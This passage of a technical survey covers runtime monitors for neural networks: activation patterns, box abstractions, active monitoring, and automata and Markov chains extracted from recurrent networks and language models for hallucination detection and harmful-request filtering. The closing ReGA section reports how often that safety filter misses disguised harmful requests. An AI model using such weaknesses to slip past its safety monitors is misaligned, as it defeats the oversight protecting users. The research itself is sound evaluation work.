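| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With larger values of γ, each warning is more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor misses more errors, which the table does not show. The MNIST network misclassified 119 of 10,000 images (1.19%). With γ = 0, the monitor raised 766 warnings and caught 82 of these errors. With γ = 2, it raised 60 warnings, caught 19 errors and missed the other 100. The traffic-sign figures look better but are probably based on very few images. They are consistent with a sample of 240 images and 11 warnings at γ = 3, 6 of which were correct.

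Cheng and colleagues stress that the monitor warns only when a pattern is absent from the stored set. They expect this guarantee to make a monitor easier to certify than one that relies on probabilities, since real traffic will differ from any test set. But a warning does not mean that the network's prediction is wrong. On MNIST, even with γ = 2, about two thirds of the warnings were for images that the network had classified correctly.

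### Drawing boxes around the recorded values

An on/off pattern does not record how strongly a neuron responds. In the toy network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the inputs (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.2) all switch on both hidden neurons, with activations of at most 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. An on/off monitor built from these inputs would also accept (0.9, 0.1), which switches on both neurons but produces larger activations of 1.0 and 0.8.

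Henzinger and colleagues therefore keep the values themselves. They build their monitor in three steps for each class:

1. Run the training inputs of that class through the network and record the activations at the watched layer. Keep only the inputs that the network classifies correctly, since this helped the monitor catch more novelties.
2. Divide the recorded points into clusters with k-means. The program keeps adding clusters until the relative improvement in fit falls below a threshold τ.
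3. Draw the tightest box around each cluster, by taking the smallest and largest recorded value of each neuron.

When the deployed network predicts a class, the monitor checks whether the current activations lie in any of that class's boxes. If they do, the monitor accepts the prediction; otherwise, it rejects the prediction and outputs "do not know". For a layer with d neurons, each box is stored as 2d numbers, regardless of how many training inputs were used to build it, and checking it takes time proportional to d. The method works for any activation function, unlike on/off patterns, which are specific to ReLU.

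Their worked example has a watched layer of two neurons and two classes, here called A and B. The four training inputs of class A produce the activations (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The five inputs of class B produce (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). With one cluster per class, the boxes are

A: [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]

B: [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]

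Suppose a new input produces (0.45, 0.5) and the network predicts A. Both values lie within A's ranges, so the monitor accepts the input, although no training input produced this pair. If another input produces (0.2, 0.4), the monitor rejects it whichever class the network predicts, because the point lies outside both boxes. The monitor accepts an input that produces (0.02, 0.3) if the network predicts B, but rejects it if the network predicts A.

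An on/off monitor can reject activations that a box accepts. If the toy network's recorded activations are (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4), the box around them contains (0.2, 0.2). Both neurons are on at that point, a pattern that was never recorded, so an on/off monitor with γ = 0 would reject it.

### What the boxes guarantee

The monitor never rejects an input used to build its boxes, but it can reject a normal member of a class whose activations lie just outside the recorded range. The boxes rule out such false alarms only if they have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. No finite sample can establish convergence, because even if the last thousand inputs did not enlarge any box, the next one might.

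Convergence doesn't help detect novel inputs whose activations fall inside a box. More data can only make the boxes larger, so it reduces false alarms but can increase misses. Henzinger and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest running another detection method in parallel to catch those inputs.

### Tests with hidden classes

Henzinger and colleagues imitated novel inputs by training networks on only some of a dataset's classes and testing them on all the classes. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs dataset, starting with two known classes and adding more. They compared the boxes with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 and, on the two simpler datasets, also with on/off patterns.

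The softmax thresholds performed poorly when the network knew few classes, even after an adjustment that made them stricter in those cases. Henzinger and colleagues found the boxes effective at detecting novelties. For the traffic signs, however, each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to come close to converging, so they used a coarser clustering and enlarged every box by 10%.

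They also simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, but the larger boxes often detected almost as many novelties as before.

When the monitor watched several layers and accepted an input only if it passed the check at every layer, it raised more warnings, and most of the additional warnings were correct. On MNIST, this helped mainly when the network was trained on few classes. With many known classes, monitoring the last hidden layer alone was precise enough. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms.

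Boxes were also faster to check than on/off patterns. On MNIST, checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds with boxes on four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns on a single layer. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the on/off patterns, but the 8 seconds seem to leave out clustering, which took another 159 seconds on average. If so, the boxes took longer to build overall. The on/off monitor ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes on a layer with 84 neurons, though monitoring only some of the neurons, as Cheng and colleagues did, avoids this.

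### Why a tighter shape did worse

Boxes ignore every relation between neurons, so a more precise shape might work better. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which also limit the sum and difference of each pair of neuron values. In the worked example, class A's box includes the corner (0.3, 0.51), where the first neuron is at its lowest value and the second at its highest. No training input came close to that combination, and an octagon would exclude it.

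On MNIST, octagons around one layer detected fewer novelties and raised more false alarms than boxes around four layers. They also took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for the boxes. A tighter shape generalises less from the recorded points, so it rejects more inputs, both familiar and novel. Octagons also need a number of constraints that grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the same computation is better used on boxes in additional layers. Balls failed because they have the same radius in every direction, while neurons vary over very different ranges, so the balls had to be too large to exclude much.

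A monitor has to accept normal inputs that were not in the data used to build it, so some of the empty space in a box is useful. In verification, by contrast, a more precise shape is always at least as good if it is feasible to compute, because the goal is to cover all of the network's possible outputs and nothing else.

### Recording mistakes as well

Henzinger and colleagues discard the training inputs that the network misclassifies, whereas Wu and colleagues build separate boxes for them. For each class, Wu and colleagues' monitor has "good" boxes around the activations of inputs correctly assigned to that class and "bad" boxes around those of inputs wrongly assigned to it. The monitor accepts a prediction if the activations lie only in a good box, reports "uncertain" if they lie in both a good and a bad box, and rejects the prediction in all other cases.

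In their example, the network assigns six training inputs to class 1, four of them correctly. The correct ones form two clusters, which gives two good boxes:

[0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]

The two mistakes give one bad box:

[0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]

The boxes do not overlap, so the monitor never reports uncertainty. It accepts a new input with activations (0.14, 0.13) and rejects one with (0.58, 0.56), which lies in none of the boxes. Without clustering, there would be a single good box, spanning 0.078 to 0.79 in the first activation and 0.062 to 0.71 in the second, and the monitor would accept (0.58, 0.56). The bad box would lie entirely inside the good one, so the monitor would report uncertainty for any input whose activations resemble those of a past mistake.

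An "uncertain" answer can mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network itself does not separate right from wrong answers at that layer. Splitting the clusters further helps to distinguish the two cases, because it removes the overlap only in the first. If the clusters are split too far, however, a box may contain only a single point, and Wu and colleagues warn that such boxes are pointless.

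Clustering coverage shows how much empty space clustering removes. The single large box is divided into equal cells, with as many divisions in each dimension as there are data points, and the coverage is the share of cells that the small boxes touch. In one example, five points in two dimensions give 25 cells. One small box touches four cells and the other touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. For real layers, the program only estimates the coverage, but the upper and lower bounds differed by less than a thousandth.

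One experiment used 480 monitors for an MNIST network, one for every combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings, with 10,000 pictures of clothing as novel inputs. Few monitors rejected many digits, but at most settings they accepted a large number of the clothing images, even though clothes look nothing like digits. Much finer clustering greatly reduced these misses. False alarms usually became noticeable only when τ fell below about 0.1.

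The best settings varied from class to class, and for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9 the setting made no difference. The output layer was the best to watch on MNIST, but the fourth layer from the end was usually better on FashionMNIST, and Wu and colleagues found no rule that predicts which layer to choose. Without such a rule, a monitor has to be tuned on examples of novel inputs, which is difficult in practice because nobody knows in advance what those will look like.

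It is also doubtful how much the bad boxes contributed here. The network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 mistakes, or 14 per class on average. With so few examples, the bad boxes can describe only a small share of the ways the network goes wrong. They should be more useful for a less accurate network.

### Asking a person about rejected inputs

*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that encounters new kinds of objects in its owner's home and should learn them over time instead of rejecting them forever. In active monitoring, the program asks a person for the correct class of each rejected input, then uses the answers to update the monitor or the network.

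This requires a monitor that can express how unusual an input is. Lukina and colleagues keep the clusters but replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. For a cluster with centre c and a surrounding box with radius r_i in dimension i, the distance of a point p is

d(p) = the largest value of |c_i − p_i| / r_i over all dimensions i

If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. Dividing by the radius puts neurons with wide and narrow ranges on the same scale. The monitor raises a warning when the distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1 for every class.

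In the earlier example, the four points of class A have mean (0.4, 0.48), and half the width and height of their box are 0.11 and 0.03. The point (0.45, 0.5) has distance 0.67, determined by the second neuron, so the monitor accepts it. The point (0.2, 0.4) has distance 2.67 and causes a warning. But the training point (0.52, 0.48) has distance 0.12/0.11 = 1.09, so the monitor rejects it too. This can happen because the mean of a cluster need not be the middle of its box. The distance is more flexible than a box, but it therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor accepts all its training inputs.

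What happens after a warning depends on the person's answer. If the network was right, the warning was a false alarm. Once fewer than 90% of warnings are correct, the program moves the cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the class's threshold from t to

t + (d − t)·s*/s

Here d is the distance of the falsely rejected input, s is the number of samples collected for the class, and s* is a fixed number of samples considered enough to learn a class. If s is twenty times s*, a false alarm at distance 1.5 raises a threshold of 1 to only 1.025, so a single outlier has little effect.

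If the network was wrong, the program saves the input with its correct label. When it has enough samples of a new class, or when the network's accuracy falls below 95% of its original level, the program retrains a copy of the network with a new output layer and builds clusters for the new class. Lukina and colleagues intend this copy to assist the monitoring, not to replace the original network.

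They tested this on five datasets, with about half the classes known at the start. The person could label at most 5% of the images, or 10% for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over five runs. A warning counts as correct if the network's prediction was wrong, whether or not the class was new.

| Dataset | Distance | Boxes | Softmax below 0.9 | Random warnings |
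|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% | 71% | 48% |
| FashionMNIST | 74% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 41% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% | 29% |
| EMNIST | 81% | 71% | 69% | 39% |

On four datasets, the distance monitor came first and sent the person the fewest queries. On the traffic signs, only random warnings did worse. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the paper, explains that signs share many features, so once the monitor has learned most of them, a new sign can lie very close to a known one.

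These percentages leave out the novelties that passed without a warning, so a cautious monitor can score well by warning rarely. There are signs of this on EMNIST, where the network learned 42 of the 47 classes with the distance monitor but all 47 with every other method, including random warnings. Lukina and colleagues prefer fewer false alarms to faster learning, which is reasonable if the person's time is the main constraint.

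On the traffic signs, the retrained network reached 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for a network trained on all classes from the start. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 54% and 79%. Retraining the monitor for CIFAR-10 took about 41 minutes because the step that simplifies the activations before clustering is slow. Lukina and colleagues assume in their experiments that someone can always supply the right label immediately, but they note that such a person may not exist for medical images, for example.

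### Training the network to suit its monitor

A monitor works best when the activations of each class lie close together, but ordinary training does not aim for this. Kueffner and colleagues therefore retrain the network with a second objective, which is to reduce the distance between each training input and its nearest cluster centre. They minimise

α·β·(distance) + (1 − α)·(classification error)

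The factor β brings the two terms to the same scale. The weight α depends on the network's accuracy and falls to zero if the accuracy drops to a chosen minimum, so the program then returns to ordinary training. With a minimum of 90%, α is 0.9 at 100% accuracy and about 0.68 at 95%.

In active monitoring, this raised the share of correct warnings by only one percentage point on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On the traffic signs the share did not rise, but the network learned 42 of the 43 classes instead of 37. In tests without a person, the monitor's accuracy improved in almost every setting, mainly when there were several new classes, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. The drawback is that the monitor now changes the network, so any proof about the original network would have to be repeated for the retrained one.

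### Box monitors on larger networks

More recent work applies boxes to other tasks. *BAM* (2024) adds them to networks that locate objects in images, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses them with a network that finds runways for landing aircraft. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) places boxes around activations in the added layers of a fine-tuned language model to filter out questions beyond its competence. An earlier paper, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), presents a variant for both on/off patterns and boxes that uses proved bounds on the neurons' values.

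Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) combine the two original ideas in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. For fully connected ReLU networks, they cluster training inputs by the Hamming distance between their on/off patterns, then draw boxes around the actual values. For convolutional networks, where the same filter runs over the whole image, they summarise each filter by its smallest and largest response and by the share of positions at which it is on. An input's score is the number of monitored values that fall outside the nearest box. The best version calculates this score for every class and averages the results, weighted by the network's softmax scores.

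The test measured how often a method gives a randomly chosen novel image a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where chance is 50%. On a standard network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the boxes reached 95% when the novel images were clearly different from the familiar ones and 79% when they were similar. The best competing method, SCALE, reached 97% and 81%. On two vision transformers, the boxes did better than every other method tested on similar images, with 82% and 83%.

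Averages of this kind can make a monitor look more usable than it is. On the standard ImageNet network, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the similar novel images would also reject about 66% of the familiar ones. Catching 95% of clearly different images would mean rejecting 22% of the familiar ones. The monitors' designers ran all of these tests, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence.

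## Letting the abstract model make the classification

A monitor can reject the network's classification but cannot provide a better one. Some researchers let the abstract model choose the class instead. An abstract model can be small enough to run much faster than the network and simple enough for a person to read, for example as a diagram with five states. It can also assign an input to none of the classes.

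### Replacing the network, overruling it, or answering another question

An abstract model that replaces the network takes the input and outputs the class, so the network no longer has to run. This works only if the abstract model does not need the network's internal values, which rules out most models built from activations.

An abstract model can also run alongside the network and override its classification in some cases, which must be specified. If the abstract model overrode the network whenever they disagreed, the final classification would always be the abstract model's, and the network would be unnecessary. Overriding improves accuracy only if the abstract model is correct more often than the network in the chosen cases.

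A third use is to classify something outside the network's own task from its internal states, such as whether a request to a language model is harmful. Fidelity does not matter here, because the network produces no such classification for the abstract model to match. The abstract model has to classify better than the alternatives, such as asking a second language model.

### Turning a box monitor into a classifier

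The earlier monitoring example had a watched layer of two neurons and one box for each of two classes:

A: [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]

B: [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]

The monitor used the network's prediction to decide which box to check. An abstract model that makes the classification itself has no such prediction, so it checks every box, and the activations may lie in one box, several, or none. The rules below illustrate what a designer would have to decide and have not been tested as a method.

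If the activations lie in only one box, the program can output that box's class. The point (0.45, 0.5) lies only in A's box, so the program outputs A. For (0.02, 0.3) it outputs B, whatever the network would have predicted. When the network predicted A for this point, the monitor rejected the prediction, but the classifier replaces it with B, which may itself be wrong.

Boxes A and B do not overlap, but suppose a third class C has the box [0.5, 0.7] × [0.47, 0.6]. The point (0.51, 0.49) then lies in two boxes, and the program needs a rule for ties. It could report uncertainty or choose the class with the nearer centre. Another option is to remove overlaps while building the boxes. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019) describes Simpson's 1992 fuzzy min-max network, which does this. It expands a box to take in each new training example,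 then shrinks overlapping boxes of different classes by as little as possible. In the example, one could end A's box and start C's at 0.51 in the first neuron. But (0.52, 0.48), one of A's own training points, would then lie only in C's box, so the monitor's guarantee for its training inputs would no longer hold.

The point (0.2, 0.4) lies in no box, so the natural answer is "none of these". If the application requires a class, the program must measure how near the point is to each box. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection Using Fuzzy Hyperboxes* (2022) gives a popular measure, a score that is 1 inside a box and falls as a point moves away. The score depends only on the dimension in which the point is furthest outside the box, so a point that is 0.1 outside in one dimension scores the same as one that is 0.1 outside in all of them.

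The choice of measure can change the classification, and the boxes alone give no reason to prefer one measure over another. The point (0.15, 0.3) is outside A's box by 0.15 in both neurons and outside B's by 0.11 in the first neuron only, so this score favours B. Active monitoring instead measures the distance in each dimension from the mean of a class's training points, (0.4, 0.48) for A and (0.012, 0.318) for B, and divides it by half the width of the box. The larger of the two results is 0.18/0.03 = 6 for A and 0.138/0.02 = 6.9 for B, so this distance favours A.

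A box classifier of this kind cannot replace the whole network, because the network still has to compute the activations. If the boxes surround the last hidden layer, they replace only the output layer. The boxes are also hard to interpret. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that each hidden value is a linear function of the input while the on/off pattern stays the same, so within one pattern a box amounts to a list of linear inequalities on the input. But a large box usually spans many patterns, and the inputs that fall into it can form many separate fragments.

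There is almost no direct evidence on how well such a classifier would work. Simpson's method and its successors draw boxes around the input data, not around a trained network's activations. *Operational Decision Support in the Presence of Uncertainties* (2017) describes one successor that has a separate output for boxes without a class label. For hidden activations, Henzinger and colleagues use boxes to accept or reject predictions, and Yahiaoui and colleagues use them to score how unusual an input is. Neither group reports how often the boxes alone would give the right class. The "bad" boxes in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* come closest to replacing the network's classification, because they mark where it has made mistakes. But each one combines all the inputs wrongly assigned to a class, whatever their true classes were, so it can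 justify rejecting a prediction but cannot identify the right class.

### Classifying by on/off patterns

The evidence is better for activation patterns. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) recorded which neurons were active across whole networks and tried to recover the class from these patterns alone, using simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the most common class among the stored patterns closest to its own. For five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the recovered class was correct for 98.6% to 99.5% of test images. For the wider fully connected networks tested on CIFAR-10, it was correct for about 50%, similar to the accuracy of the networks themselves.

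The patterns keep most of the information about the class, but a classifier that uses them is not small. It has to run the whole network to get each pattern, and a nearest-neighbour classifier must also store the patterns of the training images. He et al. found that almost every training image had its own pattern. A classifier that accepted only exact matches would therefore recognise very few new images, so classification depends on how the distance between patterns is measured.

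Patterns from an earlier layer can save some computation. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, in which a decision tree finds patterns at a middle layer that are each associated with a single class. If a new input matches one of these patterns, the program outputs that class and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, the network runs to the end. Patterns from a later layer need to approximate less of the network, but they also save less computation.

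Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, describe such patterns with algebra. They write each activation pattern as a list of zeros and ones, which they call a "neural code". For each class, they collect the patterns that its inputs produce and treat all others as forbidden. They then find polynomials that are all zero on every allowed pattern, while at least one is nonzero on each forbidden pattern. To test whether an input belongs to the class, one checks whether all the polynomials are zero at its pattern.

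Their small example is a network for XOR, the function that is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neurons x1 and x2 are the inputs, x3 is on if at least one input is on, and x4 is on if both are:

| Inputs that are on | x3 | x4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | 0 |
| Only x1 | on | off | 1 |
| Only x2 | on | off | 1 |
| Both | on | on | 0 |

The polynomials for class 1 are x4, 1 − x3, x1·x2 and 1 − x1 − x2. All four are zero exactly when x4 is off, x3 is on, and just one of x1 and x2 is on. In this example, the codes do classify inputs, by a rule that a person can read.

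Yerrapati and colleagues state a theorem that this works for any trained classification network, but it holds only if no pattern occurs in two classes. For example, a network with one hidden neuron h = ReLU(x) and class scores h and 1 − h gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8 at x = 0.2, and 0.8 and 0.2 at x = 0.8. Every neuron is on for both inputs, but their classes differ, so no polynomial in the pattern can tell them apart.

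They also prove that the polynomials for a class stop changing once the sample is large enough. This follows because the number of possible patterns is finite, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how large the sample must be. Their MNIST network has 80 hidden neurons and thus up to 2^80 hidden patterns. On this network, they use the codes only to describe what neurons respond to, for example by averaging all the images that switch a neuron on. They report no classification accuracy, so the codes have been shown to classify only the four XOR inputs.

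### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Classification by an abstract model has a longer history for recurrent networks, which process a sequence such as a sentence one item at a time. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it after every word:

s_t = f(U·x_t + W·s_(t−1))

Here x_t is the current word, s_(t−1) is the previous hidden state, and U and W are trained weights. The network computes the class from the hidden state after the last word. A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it processes a sequence, but it has finitely many states, so one can draw it as a diagram. Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s.

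Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, build an automaton whose transitions have probabilities:

1. Run the network on the training texts and record the hidden state after each word.
2. Group the hidden states with k-means, so that each text becomes a sequence of cluster names with its label at the end.
3. Count how often each sequence occurs, in a tree where sequences that begin alike share a branch.
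4. Merge points in the tree that have the same latest cluster and similar continuations, and turn the counts into probabilities.

In one of the paper's examples, 80 of 100 sequences begin with cluster a. Of these, 50 continue with a and 30 with b, so the transitions to a and b have probabilities 50/80 = 0.625 and 30/80 = 0.375.

To classify a new text, the program runs the network, converts the hidden states into clusters, and follows the matching transitions in the automaton. It then computes the probability of ending at each label from the state the automaton has reached. For example, one film review admits that the film is no rival to a better one but praises it as "fine". With two clusters, the review's sequence is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, changing from 1 to 0 at the word "fine". The automaton ends in a state from which "positive" has a probability of 0.85 and "negative" 0.15.

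Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial languages and on two sets of film reviews, RTMR and IMDB, with two common types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU. These are the results for the reviews:

| Reviews and network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTMR, LSTM | 77.5% | 76.0% | 93.5% |
| RTMR, GRU | 77.3% | 76.3% | 92.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.4% | 82.6% | 95.3% |
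| IMDB, GRU | 84.2% | 79.6% | 85.5% |

In a separate comparison, an older method that kept only the most frequent transition from each state reached a fidelity of 64% on RTMR and 62% on IMDB, compared with 89% and 96% for the probabilistic automata. An exact learning algorithm was about three percentage points better on the artificial languages, but it ran out of time on the reviews, which have a far larger vocabulary.

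These automata cannot replace the network, because they need its hidden states for every new text. Dong and colleagues say they built the automaton to help interpret the network, not to make predictions. The high fidelity is also less surprising because the network computes its answer from the last hidden state, so the last cluster may already contain most of the information about the answer.

The automata can also be large. With two clusters they had five states, but with ten clusters the one for IMDB had 1,505, too many to read as a diagram.

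Dong and colleagues also used the automata to detect texts that someone had manipulated to fool the network. Such manipulations usually change a text just enough to flip the predicted class, so the program divides the automaton's probability for the network's label by its probability for all other labels, and flags the text if this ratio is low. With the best number of clusters, the AUC (the chance that a random manipulated text gets a lower ratio than a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5) was about 0.85 on RTMR and 0.93 on IMDB. Detection was worst with only two clusters, which give the most readable automata, and the AUC was then between 0.57 and 0.77.

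### Automata that need only the words

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, build automata that can replace the network. They run the network on the training texts and cluster its class probabilities after each word. For every word σ in the vocabulary, they count how often it moves the network from one cluster to another, and turn the counts into a matrix E(σ) of transition probabilities. The automaton then scores a text w1, w2, …, wn by multiplying

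I·E(w1)·E(w2)·…·E(wn)·F

where I marks the starting state and F holds the average class probabilities of each cluster. The calculation uses only the words, so the network is no longer necessary.

The difficulty is that most words are rare. One of their two datasets, a collection of news titles, has about 206,000 words in all, of which 20,317 are different. They estimate that half of the different words occur no more than about twice, while the automaton has 40 clusters, so for most words and most clusters there is no transition to count.

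They fill each missing row with transitions from similar clusters, mixed with some probability of staying in the same cluster. Suppose a word has moved the network from cluster 1 to cluster 1 once and to cluster 2 three times, and from cluster 2 to each of them once, but has never occurred in cluster 3. If cluster 1 is similar enough to cluster 3 that its transitions count double, the combined counts for moving to clusters 1 and 2 are 2·(1, 3) + (1, 1) = (3, 7). With a 50% chance of staying in cluster 3, the missing row becomes 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5.

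The new rule raised fidelity on the news titles to 80%, compared with 26% with zeros in the gaps and 60% with equal probabilities. Two further improvements raised it to 84%. One gives the automaton an extra chance of staying in its current state at every word, which preserves more of the context, and the other adds altered copies of the training texts. On Wikipedia comments, which the network classified as toxic or not toxic, the final fidelity was 94%.

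Wei, Zhang and Sun do not report the automata's accuracy. The network for news titles classified 81% of titles correctly, so an automaton that agrees with it on 84% of titles could be right on between 65% and 97% of them. That range is too wide to justify replacing the network with the automaton.

The main argument for replacing the network is speed. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) suggest using an extracted automaton as "a poor man's RNN" on small devices, and found their automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the original networks. However, they had trained those networks to imitate randomly generated automata, so a good automaton was sure to exist. Recurrent networks can also compute functions that no such automaton can. For balanced parentheses, which can be nested to any depth, Okudono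 and colleagues obtained a good approximation only up to a certain depth.

### Markov chains over a language model's states

Large language models have since replaced recurrent networks for most work with text. They also produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and have a hidden state at each token, but that state consists of thousands of numbers. Their vocabulary is too large for a separate transition matrix per token, so researchers use a Markov chain, which records how likely each state is to follow another, regardless of which token caused the change.

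The method usually starts by reducing each hidden state to fewer numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It then clusters the results and estimates the transition probabilities between clusters. Finally, it uses labelled examples to link states or transitions to the property of interest.

In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this approach to detect inputs written in an unusual style, manipulated inputs, and untrue answers from the model. They tested three language models on seven datasets with 180 combinations of settings. The best AUC for manipulated inputs was 0.83, but performance depended heavily on the settings.

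Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, concentrate on untrue answers. Their tool, PoLLMgraph, fits one Markov chain to the hidden states of true answers and another to those of false ones. For a sequence of clusters o1, …, on and a label y (true or false), it computes

P(y)·P(o1 | y)·P(o2 | o1, y)·…·P(on | o(n−1), y)

and chooses the label with the larger value. As a made-up example, suppose that true answers stay in cluster u with a probability of 0.9 and move from u to v with a probability of 0.1, while for false answers both probabilities are 0.5. If both labels are equally common and all answers start in u, the sequence u, u, v gives 0.9·0.1 = 0.09 for "true" and 0.5·0.5 = 0.25 for "false". The program would call the answer false.

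A second version is a hidden Markov model, which adds another layer of unobserved states behind the clusters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88 for four models with 13 billion parameters. The plain Markov chain reached 0.64 to 0.73, and the best earlier method for each model reached 0.64 to 0.67. The hidden Markov model's lead was smaller on HaluEval, another question set, where it reached 0.71 to 0.75 and earlier methods reached at most 0.67. Fewer than 100 labelled answers were enough for good results.

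Zhu and colleagues credit the gains to following the transitions between states, but the formula for the better version does not fit this explanation well. To simplify the final calculation, they replace the probability of each hidden state given the previous one with its probability given only the label, so the score depends on which states occur but not on their order. Transitions still influence how the program learns the hidden states, but the plain Markov chain, which uses them directly, did worse.

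The labels are another weak point because they came from a fine-tuned language model rather than people. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tool on some topics and tested it on others, the AUC fell to around 0.7. The tool also classified as factual an answer claiming that the universe consists of parallel universes with their own timelines.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about all such results, which is that hidden states can detect errors well on their own and still add little to what the output already shows. Studies of hidden states often compare them with simple methods that use only the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang first combined the available output information into a strong detector. Adding hidden states to it then raised the AUC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions.

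### Sorting requests into safe and harmful

In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) use a Markov chain to decide whether a language model should answer a request. They argue that earlier chains needed hundreds to millions of states because those chains were built to cover everything in the hidden states. ReGA keeps only a few directions related to safety.

To find them, the program runs the language model on 256 safe and 64 harmful requests, both with and without their answers, and records the hidden states at the middle layer. Principal component analysis reduces each one to eight numbers, and k-means groups these into 32 clusters. Each cluster gets a safety score u, the share of its training texts that are safe. The transition probabilities come from safe texts only, so an unlikely transition suggests that a text is unusual. The score of a new text adds up both parts over its last few states:

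score = (sum of u over the states) + (sum of the transition probabilities between them)

If the score is below a threshold, the program refuses the request. It repeats the check on the finished answer, and both checks must succeed before the user sees the answer.

One worked example uses the last five states and a threshold of 5.34. A request for code to exploit software flaws stays in a mostly safe cluster (u = 0.92) for three states, then moves to a mostly harmful one (u = 0.12) for two. The state scores add up to 3.0, and the transition probabilities (0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00) add 1.8. The total of 4.8 is below the threshold, so ReGA refuses the request. A request for three tips on staying healthy scores 6.5, which is above the threshold.

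The main tests covered six open models with about 7 billion parameters: Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral, Koala and Baichuan. On new examples from the two datasets that supplied the training texts, the average AUC was 0.975 for requests and 0.985 for whole conversations. Koala had the lowest score, 0.89 for requests. Three larger models, with 13 or 14 billion parameters, reached at least 0.98. For requests, the states alone gave an average of 0.920 and the transitions alone 0.865, so adding the transitions to the states improved the classification here.

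All the safe examples came from one dataset (Alpaca) and all the harmful ones from another (AdvBench), so ReGA could partly be detecting differences in style. Tests on other datasets are therefore more informative. With the threshold that worked best on the training texts, ReGA caught 87% of harmful inputs on average and accepted 97% of ordinary ones. For Koala, it caught only 53% of the harmful inputs.

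ReGA did much worse when the wording disguised the purpose of a request, catching 35% of such requests on average and only 14% in the hardest collection. The share it caught also varied with the kind of harm, from 76% of requests on inappropriate topics and 72% of requests for hate speech to 47% of requests for help with crimes and 36% of requests for advice that only a professional should give. A filter that misses about two thirds of disguised requests would need other defences beside it, although Wei and colleagues describe it as useful protection against attacks.

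They compared ReGA with four other methods, using one dataset of harmful requests (HarmBench) and one of ordinary conversations (Chat 1M). The figures are averages over the six models:

| Method | Harmful requests caught | Ordinary requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 97% |
| Small neural network on the same hidden states | 56% | 99% |
| Markov chain without the safety directions, as in LUNA | 21% | 87% |
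| Asking the language model itself to judge | 50% | 64% |
| Rejecting text that the model finds improbable | 4% | 89% |

The improvement over the LUNA-style chain supports the idea of choosing relevant directions first. The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The small neural network accepted slightly more ordinary requests than ReGA, so a stricter threshold might have closed part of the gap. When asked to judge requests themselves, individual models caught between 0% and 99% of the harmful ones, which is little evidence of how well a separate, stronger judge could do. This method took 2.86 seconds per request, compared with 0.01 for ReGA.

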